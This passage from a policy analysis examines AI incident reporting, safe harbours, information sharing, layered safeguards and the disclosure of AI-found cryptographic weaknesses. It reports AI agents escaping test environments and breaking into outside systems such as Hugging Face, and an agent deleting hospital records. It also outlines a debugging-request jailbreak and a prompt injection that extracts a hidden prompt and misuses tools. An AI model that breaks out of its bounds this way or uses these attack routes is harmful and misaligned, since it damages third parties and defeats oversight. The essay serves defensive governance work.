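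On internal use, the recommendation would change EU law more than American state law. SB 53 already covers internal use in principle, and reports under it must state whether an incident involved internal use. The state laws fail to cover the event because they require harm or a narrow kind of deception. In the EU, the testing exemption might exclude the event entirely. Arnold and Llerena add that companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so a duty that begins at release would miss the period when outsiders know least.

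An **independent investigation** could have answered questions that OpenAI kept outside the METR and Redwood review, such as why staff allowed testing to continue in June. GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an outside investigation either. For this recommendation to work, the regulator should set the scope and approve the investigator, because otherwise the developer could exclude the same questions again. The threshold for requiring an investigation should also be fairly high. METR had counted 44 incidents by May, and one team could complete only about six investigations a year if each took eight weeks, the length of the access Anthropic agreed to give METR.

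Tracing agents and preserving data would make those investigations faster. A developer could register the internet addresses its test agents use, so that victims who find one in their logs know whom to contact. Registration would have been only a partial solution at Hugging Face, where agents also worked through other people's accounts.

### Candid reports and the courts

A useful report explains what failed, when staff found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer observes that the same information can help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when.

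OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident in August, and California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta would have had good reason to investigate even without the report, because Hugging Face had itself disclosed the break-in. But lawyers at other AI companies may still advise them to put less detail in their incident reports.

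State confidentiality rules only partly protect companies that report incidents. An exemption from public records law stops journalists and competitors from getting a report through a records request, but doesn't by itself prevent a plaintiff from asking a court for it. New York's office must also consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties from the company that filed them.

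*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour from legal liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. Depending on the wording, this could stop people from using the report against the company, or from suing over the incident at all. The broader protection would be a mistake, because it would leave Hugging Face, or the hospital whose records an agent deleted, to pay for somebody else's accident, and would weaken the developer's reason to prevent another.

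The narrower protection resembles a compromise long used in American aviation. Courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can admit its investigators' factual findings. An AI law could similarly give victims and courts access to the timeline, the systems affected and the data copied. The company's own analysis of its mistakes would go to the regulator, and plaintiffs could not use it as evidence, though they could still question staff and obtain the original logs.

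A developer might also qualify for protection only if it reported on time, preserved its records and warned the victims, and lose the protection if it had concealed anything. These conditions would have given OpenAI a reason to tell Australia sooner. The arrangement would still disadvantage victims, because the company's analysis may be the clearest explanation of what went wrong, and a small hospital can't easily reconstruct it from logs. GovAI's suggestion to pilot safe harbours therefore seems right. Regulators could compare how quickly and fully companies report with and without protection before making the protection permanent.

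Who receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by non-regulatory agencies. American pilots, for example, can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish pilots, except for accidents and crimes. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI because only a handful of companies train the leading models, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report.

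### Warning other developers and the public

One developer's disclosure can lead others to check their own systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is good evidence that sharing works, though it is worrying how much the companies had missed.

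Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the state to pass reports to other developers. The yearly summaries are supposed to inform lawmakers, but they contain only anonymised, combined information. California's first summary could say very little because, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold. The EU doesn't require companies to routinely share lessons either, although the AI Office covered incidents in a briefing to the AI Act Advisory Forum on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

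The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a voluntary agreement whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that breaks out by itself might fit the first or last category, but the agreement focuses on national security and public safety. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry brief published in May, calls for timely notice to the right people and includes loss of control among the risks.

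Kolt and colleagues propose that developers should receive information only if they contribute it. Government would get everything, including details of training, while participating developers and independent experts would get information on risks, incidents and safeguards. This would prevent a company from learning from its rivals' mistakes while hiding its own. But the rule would be counterproductive for urgent warnings. If Model K's agents discover a way out of a widely used test environment, a small laboratory that has never filed a report needs the warning as much as a large one does, and so do the people its agents might attack.

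Public disclosure draws scrutiny from people officials would not think to consult. Arnold and Llerena note that researchers, rival companies' staff and online sceptics quickly identified what OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident left out. A developer can usually publish the dates, the kind of failure and the number of victims immediately, and withhold the details of a working attack until the affected companies have repaired their systems.

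### Deployers and users of open models

A developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about. For example, if a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers and the model deletes patient records, only the hospital has the logs. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that reporting should cover the whole chain from the developer to the organisation that uses the model. They also argue that a model's autonomy, access to tools and setting are better guides to risk than the computing power used to train it.

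In an experiment published in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Such a model might fall below the 10^26 threshold, and its developer would have no way of knowing that someone had used it. The experiment does not show that such attacks are common.

Anybody can already report a critical safety incident to California, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential reporting portal. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Its definition of a critical safety incident also covers only frontier models, so a hospital's report might not qualify. A reporting duty for deployers could start with agents that can change medical records, move money or control equipment.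 A small organisation shouldn't have to investigate the model's training, but it could report what the agent did, which model and tools the agent used, and whether the organisation kept the logs.

Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome and requiring reporters to document their conflicts of interest. They also point to a lack of standards. If one hospital counts each deleted record as an incident and another counts a whole night of deletions as one, nobody can compare their totals.

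### Keeping the reports readable

A broad duty to report could make the important reports hard to find. If 2,000 organisations each reported five near misses a month and an official spent half an hour on each report, the 10,000 reports would take 5,000 hours a month. That is the work of about 31 full-time staff, almost as many as the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit. Companies worried about penalties would probably add to the workload by reporting every blocked connection.

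The amount of detail can vary with the event. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for many events, and a simple notice first when a full report would distract staff from stopping the harm. For example, a developer could report an agent's entry into an outside system within 72 hours, but send monthly counts of attempts that its controls blocked, with a separate report for any new method. If only 1% of the 10,000 near misses needed individual attention, officials would spend 50 hours on those and about 167 hours reading the monthly counts at five minutes each, which two people could do.

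A developer shouldn't decide alone which failures are too minor to report individually. OpenAI's first failed escape on 8 May would have seemed too minor. Regulators could inspect a random sample of the events behind the monthly counts and change the categories as they learn which near misses come before serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have this rulemaking power. In the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues say the triage of incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

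## How the instruments work together and where they conflict

Each instrument depends on a record from another. Documentation records what the developer promised, and evaluators test whether the model meets those promises. The safety framework determines what decision follows from the results, and access rules put that decision into effect. Logs show where it fails, and incident findings provide the basis for revising the tests and documents. Incident reports can't help prevent further incidents unless these findings reach the people who write the next test.

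| Link | Record that must pass | Who acts on it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation to evaluation | The claim, with the exact model version, filter build and tools | Testing lead | Testers measure a different product from the one customers use |
| Evaluation to framework | The result, with the number of attempts, the effort behind them and the state of the safeguards | Internal reviewers, then the executive who decides | The executive decides from a headline figure such as "97%" |
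| Framework to access rules | A signed decision with its conditions | Head of user access | Staff give users abilities that the decision withheld |
| Access rules to logs | A list of who may do what | Monitoring team | Reviewers can't tell an authorised tester from an attacker |
| Logs to incident response | An alert with the account, time, model version and transcript | On-call lead | The failure continues until an outsider complains |
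| Incident findings to tests and documents | The cause, and a version of the failure that others can repeat | Testing lead and the card's owner | The next model passes the same inadequate test |

OpenAI used three of these instruments in sequence when it restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities because of the model's "Critical" rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Logs and alerts were less effective before the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Governments can also have gaps in their process. When US officials suspended access to Fable 5, they had a jailbreak report but no published rule for deciding how to act on one.

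The last step, writing a new test based on the incident, is probably the easiest to neglect, because by the time investigators know the cause, the service is usually running again and no customer is waiting for the test.

### One jailbreak, from first report to revised card

Suppose a software company builds a help-desk assistant on Model K, the invented model whose model card gives 97% as the share of attacks its safeguards stop. Model K's developer has promised to keep the model open to the public only while that figure is at least 95%. An administrator at one of the software company's customers pastes in the error log from a failed exploit and asks the assistant to fix the exploit. The assistant returns a working attack, and the administrator reports this to the software company.

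All the deadlines below run from that report.

| Deadline | Owner | Action | Record passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Deployer's support lead | Saves the conversation, stops the assistant from running code and writes to the contact on Model K's card | Transcript, settings and filter build |
| 24 hours | Developer's head of cyber safeguards | Repeats the attack 50 times on the public service; it works 41 times | Confirmed jailbreak with a severity rating |
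| 48 hours | Developer's incident lead | Sends all requests to repair network code to an older, weaker model | Notice to every deployer |
| 72 hours | Developer's head of monitoring | Searches 30 days of logs for similar requests and restricts suspicious accounts | List of accounts and what they obtained |
| 72 hours | Developer's general counsel | Decides whether the law requires a report, and approves a warning to other developers | The report, or a dated reason for not filing one |
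| 5 days | Developer's chief executive | Decides, on the safety reviewers' advice, whether the service still meets the 95% promise | Signed decision with conditions |
| 14 days | Developer's testing lead | Has an outside team attack a new filter with 100 variations, and runs 1,000 ordinary requests | Test report |
| 15 days | Owner of the card | Publishes a new entry as the filter goes live, and adds the attack to the regression tests | Revised system card |

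The safeguards still stop 97% of the attacks in the original test, but they stopped only 9 of the 50 repeated attempts (18%) that used the new trick. If a share *s* of all attacks uses the trick, the safeguards stop 97% − 79% × *s*. This falls below the 95% the developer promised once more than about one attack in 40 uses the trick. Attackers will favour whatever works, so the chief executive should assume that the share will exceed this and keep the temporary measure in place until the new filter passes its test.

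Suppose the new filter stops 96 of the 100 variations but wrongly blocks 38 of the 1,000 ordinary requests, up from 31. The revised card should report both figures and the four variations that still get past the filter, though the public version can leave out how they do it. The earlier card listed debugging requests as a known gap, so an auditor could fairly ask why nobody had tested them further.

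Several things could stop this process. The card might have no working contact address, or the deployer might not know which filter build it was using. If a customer's privacy agreement prevents the developer from keeping logs, the search at 72 hours will miss that customer's accounts. Each deadline also needs a default outcome in case the person responsible misses it. In this case, the restriction on network code would stay until somebody signed a decision to lift it, so a delay would inconvenience the developer more than it helped an attacker.

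### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

The temporary measure, the new filter and account monitoring may each catch the same attack. Multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that all three miss it only if they fail independently.

In a hypothetical system, refusal training misses 5% of attacks, an output filter misses 2%, and monitoring misses 50%. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through all three is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 50 in every 100,000.

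Now suppose a shared weakness defeats all three layers in 1% of cases, and the layers fail independently in the other 99%. The share of attacks that gets through is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0005, or about 1.05%. That is about 1,050 attacks in 100,000, compared with 50 if the layers always failed independently.

A fourth layer that misses only 10% of attacks would hardly help if it had the same weakness as the others, because the total miss rate would fall only to about 1.005%. Halving the shared weakness would reduce it to about 0.55%.

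Testers have to attack the whole system at once, because testing the layers one at a time can't show how many attacks get past all of them. Layers that separately miss 5%, 2% and 50% of attacks could together miss none, if another layer always catches what one misses. They could also together miss 2%, if every attack that gets past the output filter also gets past the other two.

Some shared weaknesses are technical. A filter and a monitor built from the same model may fail on the same rare language or cipher. A developer may also tune every layer on the same collection of known attacks, so that a new kind of attack gets past all of them. The error-log trick could succeed this way, because the request looks like maintenance, the answer looks like a repair and the account looks like a programmer's.

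Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that defences against single attacks rarely work well together, partly because attackers combine methods. In one example, an attacker plants instructions in a document and disguises them with unusual characters. The instructions then make the model reveal its hidden prompt and use a tool with more permissions than it needs.

Organisations can also create shared weaknesses. If one manager sets the thresholds for every layer and customers complain about false alarms just before a launch, the manager may loosen all the thresholds in the same week.

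### Missing feedback inside a developer

Layers of safeguards can also weaken together gradually. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how this could happen at a company whose staff use an AI coding agent. The same policies govern what the agent may do, how staff review its work and which alerts they see. Over months, managers grant more exceptions, staff delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and the agent produces more code for the same number of reviewers. Each change may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, and they all reduce the margin for error.

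Carlucci and colleagues studied an imaginary developer that they pieced together from published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. They applied three methods designed for systems in which accidents can happen even though no single part has failed:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis lists who controls what, and how those people learn whether their decisions worked.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis looks for ways in which a decision could cause harm, for example by coming too late.
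- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks for ways in which ordinary variations in people's work could add up to a failure.

The first method produced a list of 21 control relationships. Five have no stated feedback channel and four have no named owner.

| Responsibility | Named owner? | Stated feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model's access policy up to date | No | No |
| Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the summaries California requires | No | No |
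| Pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops | No | No |
| Deciding on capability levels and the scope of deployment | Yes, the executive safety officer | No |
| Allowing temporary internal use before a full audit is complete | Yes, the executive safety officer | No |
| Reporting incidents to the regulator | No | Yes, the incident itself |

Without feedback, an officer who allows early internal use may never learn whether it caused trouble, and so can't judge the next request any better. Carlucci and colleagues also point out that the public documents identify someone who can expand a model's internal use before an audit but nobody whose job is to cut it back.

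The second method also accounts for cases where a correct order to stop an agent comes too late to help because the warning sat in a queue or the approval took too long.

The study's main limit is that it covers only what companies and lawmakers have published, so a developer may well have an owner for each of these tasks without naming them in public. The list also shows no channel through which employees who report a concern hear back, although SB 53 requires large developers to send them monthly updates. OpenAI has since said that its incident plan will specify who can pause work, which would fill one of the gaps at that company.

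Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw the organisation differently. They also say they used language models to help read documents and suggest scenarios. They don't estimate how likely any failure is. Their third method is meant for observing people at work, which the researchers could not do, and it assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't verify some important feedback, but much weaker evidence that developers lack it.

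### Disclosure against security

Carlucci and colleagues want auditors to see more of a developer's operations, but a detailed record can also help an attacker. This conflict became unusually serious in December 2026, when it involved the mathematics behind encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

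The statement does not identify the vulnerable algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

The three state laws would probably not have required a report, because the findings do not fit their definition of a critical safety incident. A system card would not have helped either, since the models were unreleased.

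The case for withholding the method is strong. A company can often repair faulty software in days, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and attackers could use a published method throughout that time. A rival laboratory that learned even the name of an algorithm might know where to direct its own model.

Soghoian (2026) argues against so much secrecy in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Without an official account, people relied on hints. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption used on the web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred a likely target from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance. If Valsorda is right, a hostile intelligence agency could have inferred the same, and the secrecy mostly kept the answer from people with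 less expertise, such as a hospital's technicians. Soghoian also warns that a panicked migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline.

Anthropic had been more open about two earlier sets of findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

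In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its findings on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It published them on 30 November, and an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reported finding no practical break of the standards in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises the panel but notes that news of its existence had fed the rumours.

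Those were easier cases because no deployed system was in danger, but part of the November procedure would also suit the December findings. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence, then publish which systems people should replace first and how urgently, without revealing the method. Soghoian similarly wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. This is the best response to the conflict because it gives defenders what they need to plan and lets someone other than the two companies vouch for the claim that there is no immediate threat. It would still reveal roughly where the weakness lies, but the benefits seem to outweigh that risk once outside experts have started to guess.

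The government may go further and restrict the research itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The NSA is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) replies that careful disclosure is different from slowing discovery, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The argument is also persuasive because Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. If a pause covered those tests,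 the companies would have to choose safeguards for the next model without knowing which abilities those safeguards need to restrict.

### Speed against accuracy

The first public warning about the cryptographic findings came quickly and caused confusion. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*).

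*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The government's warnings can also be right, but readers had to work out why for themselves. Military secrets may have to stay secret for decades, and an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decode it later.

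The next day, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian thinks NIST was referring to the published lattice work, in which case its statement did not address the secret findings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) calls the whole process "messy and confusing".

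The agencies could have waited, but according to an Axios report quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is good advice when nothing in use is at risk, as with the lattice findings, but not when the recipient could be reducing the danger in the meantime. For that reason, OpenAI was wrong to wait a month before telling Australia about a breach.

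A better answer is to send a short notice early that states what is still uncertain. After 48 hours, Model K's developer could tell deployers that debugging requests can get past the cyber filter and advise them to stop their assistants from running code. It would add that nobody has yet tested verified accounts and that the next update will come on Friday. If the warning proves exaggerated, deployers lose one feature for a few days. The developer's lawyers may object that a mistaken first notice could be used against it in court. People would also learn to ignore the notices if false alarms were frequent, so the developer should reserve urgent ones for attacks that its staff have repeated.

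### Paperwork against safety work

Writing each notice, card and report takes time, often from people who would otherwise be testing models. The employee who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy made a similar complaint about the old version. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety work the documents displace across the industry, but a rough estimate is possible.

Suppose a developer releases 12 model versions a year and prepares four documents for each version, and each document takes 40 hours. The total is 1,920 hours a year, about one full-time job. Much of this work is repeated because all four documents need the same version numbers, test conditions and results. If staff entered those facts once in a shared register, and each document after the first for a version then took only ten hours, the total would fall to 840 hours.

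Cutting records indiscriminately would be a mistake, because a short note about the agents' message board, passed to the right people, might have stopped OpenAI from restarting its tests in July. The best response to the complaint about paperwork is to keep a record only if a named person uses it to make a decision. That rule would keep the transcript and the signed decision in the Model K example, which are part of the safety work, and drop a fourth description of the company's review committee.

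Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers report figures at regular intervals, because a description of a control doesn't show whether it still works. These figures could include the time from alert to intervention, the share of activity that staff monitor, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Developers would put summaries in public reports and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. Software could collect much of this data automatically. Regulators would have to drop some of the older descriptions they require, or the new figures would only add to the reporting work.

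Teams also have an incentive to manipulate numbers like these. A team judged on its response time can improve the figure by closing alerts without reading them, so the auditor should reopen a random sample of closed alerts.
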